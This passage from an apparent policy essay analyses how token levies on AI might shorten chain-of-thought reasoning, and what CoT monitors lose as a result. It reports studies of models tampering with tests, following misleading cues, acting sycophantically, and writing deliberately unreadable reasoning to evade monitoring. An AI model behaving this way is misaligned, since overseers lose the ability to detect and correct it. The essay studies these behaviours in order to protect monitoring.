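The flat levy cuts about 80 of the 10,000 tokens on a leading model and 3,700 on GPT-6 Luna. The surcharge cuts about 620 on every model because it is proportional to price, adding $4 per million tokens to Astra's output price and 6 cents to DeepSeek's off-peak price. The surcharge therefore gives customers of the leading models nearly eight times as strong an incentive to shorten reasoning as the flat levy does, while the flat levy has the stronger effect on customers of the cheaper models.

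Cuban would exempt open-source models, so DeepSeek's customers may never pay the levy shown in its rows. GPT-6 Luna would not be exempt, so its price would double while a close competitor's stayed the same. Many customers would probably switch models before they turned down the reasoning effort. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence: How Firms Buy and Sell AI* (2026), Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that open models already cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

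Current prices support Friedman's point that a flat levy becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. A levy of 50 cents per million output tokens would equal 100% of OpenAI's current price for GPT-6 Luna, but would have been 42% of the $1.20 it charged for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If the price of a leading model's output fell from $40 to $4, a 50-cent levy would rise from 1.25% of the price to 12.5% without any change in the law. A drafter who prefers a flat rate could tie it to an index of token prices.

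OpenAI already charges 10% more for processing in a chosen region, and Anthropic charges 10% more for processing only in the United States. The companies could see how customers respond to a surcharge by comparing the reasoning-effort settings customers choose with and without it. Firms that need regional processing may differ from other customers, so the best evidence would come from a firm that switched between standard and regional processing.

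### When the same token counts twice

The table counts each reasoning token once. But an agent makes many requests in a row, and the provider may feed the agent's earlier text back in as cached input, which is far cheaper than new text. Cached input costs 40 cents per million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.3 cents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash off-peak. If a flat levy of 50 cents per million tokens also covered cached input, it would exceed the price of that input on all three models, and would be about 167 times the price on DeepSeek.

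Suppose an agent running on Astra keeps a passage of reasoning in its context for 20 further requests. Per million tokens, the customer pays $40 to generate the passage, $10 to write it to the cache and $7.60 to read it 19 times, a total of $57.60. A levy on every token processed would apply to the passage 21 times and add $10.50, or 18% of that cost. The formula then gives a cut of nearly 11%, compared with about 0.6% if the levy applies to each token only when the model generates it.

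The agent could also avoid much of this charge by deleting old reasoning from its context once the developer's monitor has read it. Even so, a drafter who wants a flat levy to have little effect on reasoning should exclude cached input.

### Subscriptions

A flat levy matters more under subscriptions, because the provider compares it with running cost rather than price. If a leading model costs the provider $5 per million tokens to run, a levy of 50 cents per million adds 10% to that cost and reduces the best reasoning length by 6.2%. For a customer who pays $40 per million tokens, the same levy reduces it by 0.8%.

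The effect of a percentage levy depends on whether it applies to the subscription fee or to the list price of the tokens used. In *Fable 5 Goes Paid*, Park (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day on a $100-a-month subscription. A 10% levy on the fee would add $10 for the month, and shorter reasoning would not reduce it. If the levy applied to the list price instead, the tax for that one day would be $11.04, and using fewer tokens would lower it.

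A percentage levy is not necessarily gentler than a flat one, because charging it on list price creates a very strong incentive to shorten reasoning. On a model with a $40 output price, the provider would owe $4 per million tokens, or 80% of its assumed $5 running cost, and the best length would fall by 32%. Even the 2% rate in H.R. 10044 would add 80 cents, or 16% of running cost, and shorten reasoning by about 9%. The 2% estimate applies only to a company that owes the bill's token-based amount, and only if the Treasury values subscription tokens at list price.

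Subscribers also have a reason to want shorter output, since most plans limit use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so customers can do more within their usage limits. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes subscriptions as a menu of token budgets from which customers choose based on their expected use. A provider could respond to a levy by shrinking those budgets or raising the fee, without changing the model's reasoning. OpenAI now also charges by the token for some ChatGPT use, where the customer's per-token price applies again.

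### What already pushes reasoning to be shorter

Computing cost, which is already included in c, is the most obvious pressure, and developers respond to it. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which lowers the cost of each task.

Delay can cost more than the tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, 10,000 reasoning tokens take 100 seconds, which costs $1 if an employee paid $36 an hour is waiting for the answer. The tokens themselves cost 40 cents on a leading model, and a levy of 50 cents per million tokens adds half a cent. Including the employee's time in c reduces the effect of the levy from 80 tokens to about 24.

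Companies also charge more for faster responses and less for slower ones. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast and doubles the output price to $80 per million tokens. The extra $40 is 80 times Cuban's maximum levy. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times that rate from March 2027. OpenAI also takes 30% off background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, which saves $12 and $16 per million output tokens on Astra.

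Length limits add to the pressure to shorten reasoning on long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window (the text the model can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Tokens used for reasoning leave less room for the answer and for the documents the model is working from. Long contexts also raise the model's output price from $50 to $75 per million tokens.

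None of this has kept reasoning short. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold a year. Developers kept lengthening reasoning because the results were worth more than the tokens cost.

### Whether a small levy would get lost

Luckey replied to Cuban that providers already have enough reason to be efficient, which looks right for a leading model billed by the token. A flat levy of 50 cents would shorten its reasoning by less than 1%. If reasoning length grows fivefold a year, it would make up that reduction in about two days. Ordinary price changes are also much larger than the levy. Anthropic cut the output price by $10, from $50 to $40, between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. That cut is 20 times the levy and, by the same formula, would lengthen reasoning by 16%.

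The prices of cheap models have changed by even larger proportions. In August 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would charge four times its existing rates for its V4 models at peak hours, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026). On OpenRouter, the output price of V4.1-Flash fell from 60 cents to 20 cents on 24 November and returned to 60 cents two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Customers who cope with changes like these might not reorganise anything for a levy of similar size.

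But those price changes differ from a levy in when they apply and how long they last. Customers can avoid peak rates by running work at night, and DeepSeek (2026) recommends scheduling flexible jobs off-peak, at half the peak rate. A customer who expects a price to fall again next week has little reason to adapt to it. A levy set in law applies at every hour and for years, so a developer could recover the cost of adapting to it.

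A developer that already faces other pressures to shorten reasoning still adds the levy to its costs and shortens reasoning a little further. Competition makes even small savings worth pursuing when a company can make a change once, in training, and apply it to every request. For cheap closed models and subscriptions, the levy isn't small, since the calculations above put it between a tenth of c and all of c.

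I would not expect a flat levy of 50 cents to visibly affect the reasoning of a $40 model sold by the token. It could be one of the larger influences on reasoning length for a model sold at 50 cents, or for one offered by subscription with low running costs. A 10% surcharge would have an effect between these, cutting reasoning length by around 6% where customers pay by the token and the seller passes the surcharge on.

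### A one-off redesign

So far the length of reasoning has changed a little at a time, but a developer could also make a single large change, such as training a new model to do the same work with half the tokens. It would then compare the cost of the whole project with the savings.

Cuban's estimate of $10 billion a year implies at least 20 quadrillion taxed tokens. If one company processed a quarter of them, or 5 quadrillion, and a redesign removed half of its tokens, the company would save $1.25 billion a year in levy payments. If each million tokens cost $5 to run, it would also save $12.5 billion a year in running costs.

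Only the revenue estimate and the maximum rate come from Cuban, as Digital Today reported them. The company's quarter share, the halving and the $5 running cost are assumptions.

Suppose the new model stays in use for a year. Without a levy, the company would go ahead if the redesign cost less than $12.5 billion, counting research, retraining and any sales lost because the model performed worse. With the levy, that limit would rise to $13.75 billion. The levy changes the decision only if the cost falls between those two figures.

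The $5 figure is probably too high for an average token in Cuban's base. If all 20 quadrillion tokens sold at $40 per million, customers would be spending $800 billion a year on them. His estimate makes more sense if most taxed tokens are cheap ones, from small models or cached input, and these also cost less to run. The levy then makes up more of the saving:

| Running cost per million tokens | Running cost saved | Levy saved | Levy's share of the total saving |
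|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 9% |
| $1.00 | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 33% |
| $0.50 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | 50% |

If the company doubled its price per token, the redesign might not reduce what it owes under a 10% surcharge, as with the token-based amount in H.R. 10044. Under a flat levy, the company would still save the full $1.25 billion.

These figures assume that removing a token also removes the computation behind it. A redesign that moved reasoning into the network's internal states might save much less. If the internal computation cost 80% as much as the written tokens it replaced, then at $5 per million the company would save $2.5 billion in running costs, and avoiding the levy would account for a third of the total saving. If it cost just as much, avoiding the $1.25 billion levy would be the company's only financial reason to stop writing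 the reasoning out, apart from any gain in speed.

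## Check whether developers can lower the count without changing the reasoning

The estimates above assume that a company can lower its taxable count only by having its models write less. But it could split the same text into fewer, larger tokens, report fewer tokens than its models produced, or charge for something other than tokens. Its customers could also move their work to exempt models. All of these can leave the chain of thought as long as before. If they cost little, a levy will lose revenue before it shortens much reasoning.

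### Windows, bricks and glass

England taxed houses by their windows from 1696 to 1851. *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014) uses local tax records to study 493 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. A household with nine windows or fewer owed nothing. With 10 to 14 windows it owed sixpence for every window, with 15 to 19 ninepence, and with 20 or more a shilling. The tenth window added five shillings to the bill, because the household then owed tax on all ten.

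Window counts clustered just below these steps. In the sample, 18.9% of houses had nine windows and 4.3% had ten, while 17.8% had 14 and 1.6% had 15. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 28.2% had seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so part of that difference could be regional, but region would not explain why only 2.9% of them had eight windows.

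Some households lowered their window count without losing any windows. They boarded up or camouflaged them until the tax collector had gone, or stored a few sacks of grain in a living room so that it would pass as exempt space. Others gave up daylight by bricking up windows for good, and one apartment building in Edinburgh had a whole floor of windowless bedrooms.

In 1747 Parliament introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each blocked window that someone reopened without telling the tax surveyor. That was 20 to 40 times the tax on the window. Schwab and Oates judge that the 1747 reforms reduced evasion significantly, so the clusters in their data probably consist mostly of houses that really had fewer windows. Many households still avoided the tax, but they did so by living with less light instead of hiding windows from the surveyor.

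A flat token levy would have no such steps, so it would prompt a smaller response than the clusters suggest. In a simulation that Schwab and Oates fitted to their data, the tax lowered the average from 15.9 windows to 13.9, and a 1% rise in the price of a window reduced demand by only about 0.15%. But developers can change how long their models reason with each release, whereas owners rarely rebuild a house. A token levy could have a step if the law exempted small companies but taxed every token of larger ones. Irwin and colleagues suggest charging only AI companies above a revenue threshold, which might have this effect.

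Britain taxed bricks by number from 1784 to 1850. Brickmakers responded by making larger bricks, so builders could put up the same wall with fewer of them. Parliament later taxed oversized bricks at a higher rate. Britain also taxed glass by weight from the 1740s to 1845, so glassmakers could lower the tax by making thinner, lighter glassware but not by making bigger pieces.

Two proposed taxes on data are closer to a token levy. In the 1990s the Canadian economist Arthur Cordell and others proposed a "bit tax" on information sent over networks. A company could have lowered its bill by compressing files, so that the same film took fewer bits to send, but no government introduced the tax. In 2014 Hungary's government proposed charging 150 forints per gigabyte of internet traffic, but dropped the plan within weeks after mass protests. Neither proposal produced evidence of how companies would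 have responded.

Larger bricks, compressed files and camouflaged windows lower the count without changing the product, while thinner glass and bricked-up windows change the product itself. A developer that splits text into larger tokens lowers the count without changing the reasoning, as brickmakers did with larger bricks. Training a model to leave out steps changes the reasoning, much as bricking up windows changes a house.

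### The same sentence in fewer tokens

A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens. To build one, a developer typically starts with single characters and keeps merging the pairs that most often appear together until the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, reaches a chosen size. A larger vocabulary can include longer chunks, so the same text needs fewer tokens.

A monitor would want to see a line such as "I will change the test file so that it passes." A tokenizer that gives each word and the full stop its own token counts 11 tokens. Adding single tokens for "I will", "the test file" and "so that" to its vocabulary cuts the count to 7. A flat per-token levy on the line then falls by 36%, but the monitor still reads the same words. This split is hypothetical, and most tokenizers don't let a token run across a space, but a developer could drop that rule.

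A larger vocabulary saves more tokens in some languages than in others. According to Willison, OpenAI expanded its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000 with GPT-4o in 2024. In OpenAI's example, a short greeting in Gujarati fell from 145 tokens to 33, and one in Telugu fell from 159 to 45. Spanish text needed only about 9% fewer tokens, presumably because the old vocabulary already covered common Spanish words fairly well. English reasoning would probably save no more than Spanish, unless tokens begin to span several words.

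Developers can also have reasons to prefer smaller tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, came with a new tokenizer that turns the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Anthropic said the change improved how the model processes text. Willison (2026) ran the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens with the old one and 7,335 with the new, an increase of 46%. A flat levy on that prompt would have risen by the same percentage, even though the text was unchanged. The token count for a 30-page PDF rose by only 8%. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that costs for customers on OpenRouter rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts.

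Anthropic kept the price per token the same, so smaller tokens brought in more money for the same text. If a million tokens of output became 1.35 million, the company would collect an extra $8.75 at its price of $25 per million and pay an extra 17.5 cents under a levy of 50 cents per million. A provider that moves to larger tokens loses revenue unless it raises the price of each token, and customers who compare models by that price may then leave even if their bills would stay the same.

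Under a percentage levy, making tokens larger saves no tax if the price per token rises to match. A company that uses 30% fewer tokens and charges 43% more for each has the same revenue and owes the same tax. The token-based amount in H.R. 10044 would also stay the same. Casar intended the bill's second measure, revenue, as a safeguard against companies redefining the token.

Larger tokens may also affect the reasoning itself, because the network runs fewer times to write the same line. If a hard problem requires the missing runs, the model might write more text to make up for them or make more mistakes, though its chain of thought stays readable.

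Customers can also lower the token count of their prompts. Willison describes an analysis by Oran Looney, who found that GPT-4o charged 170 tokens for an image that could hold more text than 170 text tokens. A customer could therefore send a picture of a page instead of its text, though the model might misread it. In Looney's tests, the model identified every icon in a 5-by-5 grid but failed completely at 13 by 13.

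### Tokens that nobody outside can count

A company could also keep its tokenizer unchanged and report a false token count. Nearly all the research on false counts concerns providers that report too many tokens to overcharge customers. A company trying to lower its tax would report too few, so the findings apply only partly.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could overcharge customers because the same text can be split into tokens in many valid ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and bill for four. A customer who could see the model's probabilities might reject such an unlikely split, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that reports only splits the model could plausibly have produced. With a small Llama model, a provider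 using the algorithm could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of next tokens, and by at most 0.28% when the range was narrower.

Providers have less room to understate their token counts than to overstate them. Models usually write common words with the longest tokens in their vocabulary, so a provider that reports the true text can seldom split it into far fewer tokens. To save a lot of tax, it would have to leave tokens out, and the easiest to leave out are those customers never see.

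Developers have many ways to lower the count without changing the reasoning, such as leaving hidden reasoning tokens out of it. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that these tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more. At ten to one, a provider that declared only its answer tokens would cut its output count by 91%. Sun and colleagues propose a check in which the provider commits to a coded list of its reasoning tokens and an auditor inspects a sample to test whether they are on the list and relate to the answer. The check caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens.

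That check would be much weaker against a provider trying to evade the levy. The provider could build the list from only half of its reasoning. Every token on the list would be genuine and relevant, so a sample would not reveal the missing half.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained small models to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. This approach could in principle catch counts that are too high or too low. One model's estimates were within 33% of the true length on 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks.

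A tax authority would care more about yearly totals, where errors on single requests partly cancel out. The same model's estimates were off by about 5% to 17% when summed over each test set, so a company that left out a tenth of its tokens might well escape notice. The method also relies on sample reasoning that the provider supplies. *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can defeat it, for example by tampering with those samples. A company that owed a token levy could supply samples with unusually short reasoning to make the estimates too low.

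Invoices are a better safeguard where customers pay by the token. A provider that bills a customer for a million reasoning tokens but declares none to the tax authority creates contradictory records. To reconcile them, it would have to leave the tokens off the invoice, losing $40 in revenue on a leading model to save 50 cents of levy. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared what ten resellers charged for GPT-4o with the amounts implied by their published prices and reported token counts. Eight matched exactly, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. Invoices therefore seem to match reported counts fairly well, though this comparison would not reveal a false count.

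Sellers who bill by the token have a strong reason to raise the count. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 services that offer GPT models in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026). They found signs of padded output in seven but do not treat these as proof of wrongdoing. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would hardly change the incentive to pad on a model priced at $40 per million, because the seller would still keep $39.50 for every million tokens of padding.

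Subscriptions, free use and a company's internal use produce no per-token invoice. If a levy covers them, the provider's records may be the only evidence of how much a model reasoned. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep independent logs, but a developer that runs its models in its own data centres would be logging its own usage.

England had a similar problem with its hearth tax, which preceded the window tax. Collectors had to go indoors to count hearths, and householders resented the intrusion, whereas windows could be counted from the street. Outsiders can likewise count a model's answer tokens, but they would need inside access to count its hidden reasoning tokens.

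### Selling something other than tokens

A company could avoid Weinberg's surcharge or the Oxford levy, both of which apply to token charges, by billing for something other than tokens. Suppose a model reviews a contract using 200,000 output tokens at $40 per million. A customer who buys the tokens pays $8, and a 10% levy adds 80 cents. If the company instead sells the finished review for $30 and the invoice doesn't mention tokens, there is no token charge to tax. The law would have to assign part of the $30 to tokens, and the company would argue for a small part.

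A flat levy prevents this, because the company would owe 10 cents on the 200,000 tokens however it described the sale. A levy on all AI revenue also prevents it.

The customer still gets the same review from the same chain of thought, at least at first. But a fixed price, like a subscription, gives the seller a reason to keep reasoning short. The seller can cut only so far, because its reviews must stay good enough to keep customers. A percentage levy on token charges could still shorten reasoning indirectly by moving sales to fixed prices, and that effect might be larger than the direct one.

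### Moving work outside the tax

For some customers, the simplest response to a levy is to switch to a model it doesn't cover. GPT-6 Luna costs 10 cents less per million output tokens than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does off-peak. If DeepSeek's model were exempt, Cuban's maximum rate would make Luna 40 cents more expensive. But few customers would give up a leading model to avoid a levy of about 1%.

Companies can also run an open-weight model on their own servers. Irwin and colleagues consider this a core weakness of their enforcement plan, because no cloud company is involved to count the tokens. Casar's bill would tax some of this use, but officials would first have to find it. A company that keeps its servers busy could save money this way, but one that needs a model for an hour a day would probably spend more on idle hardware than it saved in tax.

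Moving abroad does less to avoid a levy that is due where customers use the tokens. A developer that moves its data centres abroad still owes tax on sales to customers at home. It could gain only if customers bought from foreign suppliers that ignored the levy, or if a multinational ran its AI work through an office elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower taxes, but it concerns taxes on income and profits, so it offers little basis for predicting how much AI use would move to escape a token levy.

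Moving a task elsewhere leaves the reasoning in text but can change who reads it. If a bank moves a task from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI monitors, to an open-weight model on its own machines, the bank has the full chain of thought, but no developer monitors it. The bank would have to run its own monitor, and many customers may not. A levy that broadly exempts self-hosted models could therefore reduce monitoring without shortening any model's reasoning.

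### Which response is cheapest

The answer depends on the type of levy as much as on the technology:

| Response | Does it save tax under a flat levy? | Does it save tax under a percentage of token charges? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tokens | Yes | No, if the price per token rises to match | A new tokenizer, and perhaps lower quality |
| Leaving tokens out of the tax return | Yes | Only if the company also hides revenue | Fines and prosecution |
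| Selling finished work or subscriptions | No | Yes, unless the law assigns part of the price to tokens | New price plans |
| Using an exempt or self-hosted model | Yes | Yes | Switching, hosting, perhaps a weaker model |

The first response to a flat levy is likely to be customers of cheap closed models switching to exempt models, which they can do within days. Moving to larger tokens would take longer, because a developer would normally wait for its next model, when it has to choose a tokenizer anyway and the extra cost is small. On a leading model that customers buy by the token, a 50-cent levy is too small to justify either response.

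Under a percentage levy on token charges, new price plans look cheapest, because a company can change its invoices without retraining anything.

False reporting costs almost nothing, so whether it is profitable depends on the fine and the chance of getting caught. If the fine were 20 times the tax evaded, the lowest ratio under the 1747 window rules, a company would expect to lose money once the chance of detection passed 5%. Large developers also have investors and reputations to protect. False reporting is most tempting for subscription and internal use, where outsiders have the least to check.

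Some of these responses relieve the pressure on reasoning more than others. Suppose every provider adopts a tokenizer that packs the same text into 30% fewer tokens and keeps its price for that text unchanged. If people use as much text as before, Cuban's $10 billion a year in revenue falls to $7 billion. On GPT-6 Luna, the levy on a given passage drops from 100% of its price to 70%. The formula from the previous section then puts the best length at 7,020 of the old tokens, compared with 6,300 under the full levy and 10,000 with none. About four-fifths of the shortening remains because every token still in the count bears the levy. By contrast, if a company left reasoning tokens out of its tax return, the levy would put no pressure on it to shorten them.

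A government might try to recover the lost revenue by raising the rate from 50 cents to 71 cents. Companies with the new tokenizer would then owe as much on each passage as they did at the start, and the best length on Luna would return to 6,300. The best length for a similar model that had kept its old tokenizer would fall to about 5,530.

The law could instead tax each character, so that changing the tokenizer would not change the tax. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a provider has no incentive to misreport how it split a text into tokens only if the price depends on the characters in the text. Writing less would still save tax, so a developer that had planned to use larger tokens would have more reason to shorten the reasoning. It would also have a new reason to let models reason in Chinese, which expresses the same content in far fewer characters than English. A monitor could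 still follow the Chinese text, but many of the people who review its warnings could not read it.

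## Estimate what a monitor loses when reasoning gets shorter

A company can reduce what it owes under a per-token levy through larger tokens, new price plans or exempt models. If it still pays for each token, it can save more by having its models write less. What a monitor loses then depends on which text the models leave out.

### What each method removes

Shortening can remove repetition, remove steps or turn prose into shorthand. When the coding model alters a test file, a monitor can do without most of the repeated checks in the model's reasoning, but it needs the line about the file. Shorthand such as "tst chg, ok" would keep that evidence, but a monitor might not recognise it.

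Customers can shorten reasoning without changing the model. The simplest way is a lower effort setting, which ends the reasoning sooner. This mostly removes repeated checks when the question is easy, but it can remove steps when the question is hard. An instruction to be concise works similarly. A provider can also send easy requests to a terser model, and what a monitor loses then depends on how that model writes. We lack evidence on how such routing affects monitors.

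Developers can also train for brevity. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for being concise, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) explains, so many researchers now add a length penalty to the training score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. ThinkPrune cuts off every practice answer at a fixed number of tokens and scores what is left, so an answer already under the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and deducts points for answers that are longer or shorter. The group length penalty compares several answers to the same problem. If three correct answers run to 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, the shortest earns a bonus, the middle one earns nothing extra and the longest loses points.

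A flat levy is closest to the group length penalty because it rewards every token saved, however short the text already is. A developer that copied the levy into its training score would push the model to shorten short answers as well as long ones.

Developers can instead train a model to imitate shortened examples, a method that *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists alongside length penalties and early stopping. What the model learns depends on how the examples were shortened. It learns to skip false starts if an editor removed only those, but it may learn a terse shorthand if software deleted the words that seemed least useful.

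| Method | What it tends to remove | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort setting | Repetition on easy tasks, steps on hard ones | No |
| Sending easy requests to a terser model | Whatever the terser model leaves out | No |
| Length penalty in training | Repetition, then steps; may produce shorthand under strong pressure | Yes |
| Training on condensed examples | Whatever the editing removed; deleting single words gives shorthand | Yes |

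### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 study, has the broadest measurements. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three kinds.

In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint that a professor favours answer D, and check whether the model's answers shift. The monitor has to tell from the model's output that the hint affected its answer. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One physics question about the speed of a muon has three accepted solutions, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor looks for it. Outcome-property tests use a property of the result that the researchers can check. If a model passes the task's tests on a coding problem designed to be impossible, the researchers count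 it as having tampered with those tests, and the monitor has to spot the tampering.

The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this score does not depend on how often a model cheats, which makes it easier to compare two models.

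Intervention tests need an adjustment because some models would have given the hinted answer anyway. In an example from the paper, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71%, so a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets a perfect detection score. But in the same example, the model followed the hint in 80 cases out of 100. A monitor with a perfect score could miss a quarter of those 80 cases, so high scores on these tests can overstate how much a monitor catches.

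Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 Thinking, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini on the whole suite. They tested three models from other developers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model) only on the tasks that need no tools. They used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor. Most models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and OpenAI's tended to score higher. But the researchers tried only OpenAI models as monitors, and these may be better at reading reasoning from OpenAI models.

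When the researchers raised the effort setting, chains of thought got longer and scores generally rose. With short chains of thought, scores were generally quite low.

They also varied what the monitor could see. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw all of these usually did best. Giving the monitor more computing time helped more when it could read the reasoning. The action-only results give some idea of how well a developer could monitor a model that wrote out no reasoning.

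Reinforcement learning did little lasting harm to monitorability in the two large training runs examined, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability scores rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. The scores mostly rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens. On two sets of science and maths questions, o3 became harder to monitor as training went on, apparently because it wrote less reasoning for them.

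In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. Monitorability kept falling after the length levelled off, and some chains of thought eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". A developer that tracked only token counts would have missed this later decline.

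### Lower effort is different from training for brevity

OpenAI's results compare one model at several effort settings, or one training run at several stages. Neither comparison shows what happens when a developer trains a model to be brief. A model at a lower effort setting keeps the writing habits it learned in its original training, whereas a length penalty changes them. Over many attempts, the penalty favours the shortest text that still leads to a correct answer, and a line about altering a test file rarely helps the model reach one. Guan and colleagues expect that length penalties would, in principle, suppress any text the model doesn't need to reach its answer.

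The effort results could also overstate how much brevity hurts monitoring. A model that stops early may never reach the sentence a monitor needs, while a model trained to be concise could learn to put that sentence first. Only a test of the same monitor before and after that training can show which effect is larger.

### Monitors before and after compression

Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026. They trained three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,223 competition maths problems, using the three penalty designs described above. They then gave the models' chains of thought to a DeepSeek model acting as the monitor and scored the monitor with OpenAI's measure.

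One set of tasks tested for sycophancy, where a model shifts its advice to suit the user's known opinions. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still opened with a line about the user, such as that Greg was left-leaning, and a monitor needs little more than that line to detect sycophancy.

The other set used medical exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less. At L1's tightest target of 512 tokens, all three lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

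The failures took two forms. In one model, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue for 40% of cued answers, up from 6%. In another, the reasoning mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11%. A monitor that searches for mentions of colleagues would flag the second model's reasoning but reveal little about why the model chose its answer.

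The number of reasoning tokens left after training was a poor guide to what a monitor loses. One model wrote longer chains of thought than another but scored 0.49 against the other's 0.83, because training had shortened its reasoning by a larger proportion. A drafter therefore could not protect monitoring by setting one safe number of tokens for all models.

In 11 of 15 cases, training also made the chain of thought less useful for predicting how the model would answer a similar question, mainly because the model had become less consistent. Before training, one model answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and almost never for anyone else. After training, it answered "yes" for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main factor, so a monitor could understand its reasoning and still be misled.

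A larger model lost readability in a similar way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility. The results on graduate-level science questions were:

| Training steps with the penalty | Median reasoning tokens | Combined rating |
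|---|---|---|
| 0 | 681 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 315 | 3.62 |
| 200 | 230 | 3.48 |

The first 100 training steps removed 366 tokens and lowered the rating by 0.18 points. The next 100 removed only 85 tokens but lowered it by another 0.14, more than three times as much per token. One would expect this pattern if training removed repetition first and useful reasoning steps later. However, the rating measures how complete and readable the text is, not whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

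Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to write reasoning that better predicted its own answers. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the token savings. Those percentages imply that the retrained model wrote about 320 tokens and scored about 3.66, compared with 3.62 for the 100-step model at almost the same length. Most of the recovery may therefore have come from writing more again.

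A monitor can perform worse even when reasoning is shortened carefully. *OwlSight* (2026) tested a monitor that covers 11 categories of behaviour on existing chains of thought, after removing redundant reasoning but keeping the answers and key logical steps. The monitor's average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5 out of 100 on its fine-grained labels and from 66.8 to 60.8 on its coarse ones. No model was retrained, so the drop came entirely from the missing text. Apparently, some text that looks repetitive helps a monitor.

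Shortening can also make a model behave less safely, which gives the monitor more to catch. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters responded safely to 68.8% of harmful requests before compression and 58.8% after L1 training. Telling the original model to be concise lowered the figure to 63.0%. A method designed to preserve safe behaviour lowered it only to 65.0%, and on another model raised it from 71.5% to 82.2%. Developers that have to cut tokens therefore have some control over how much safety they lose.

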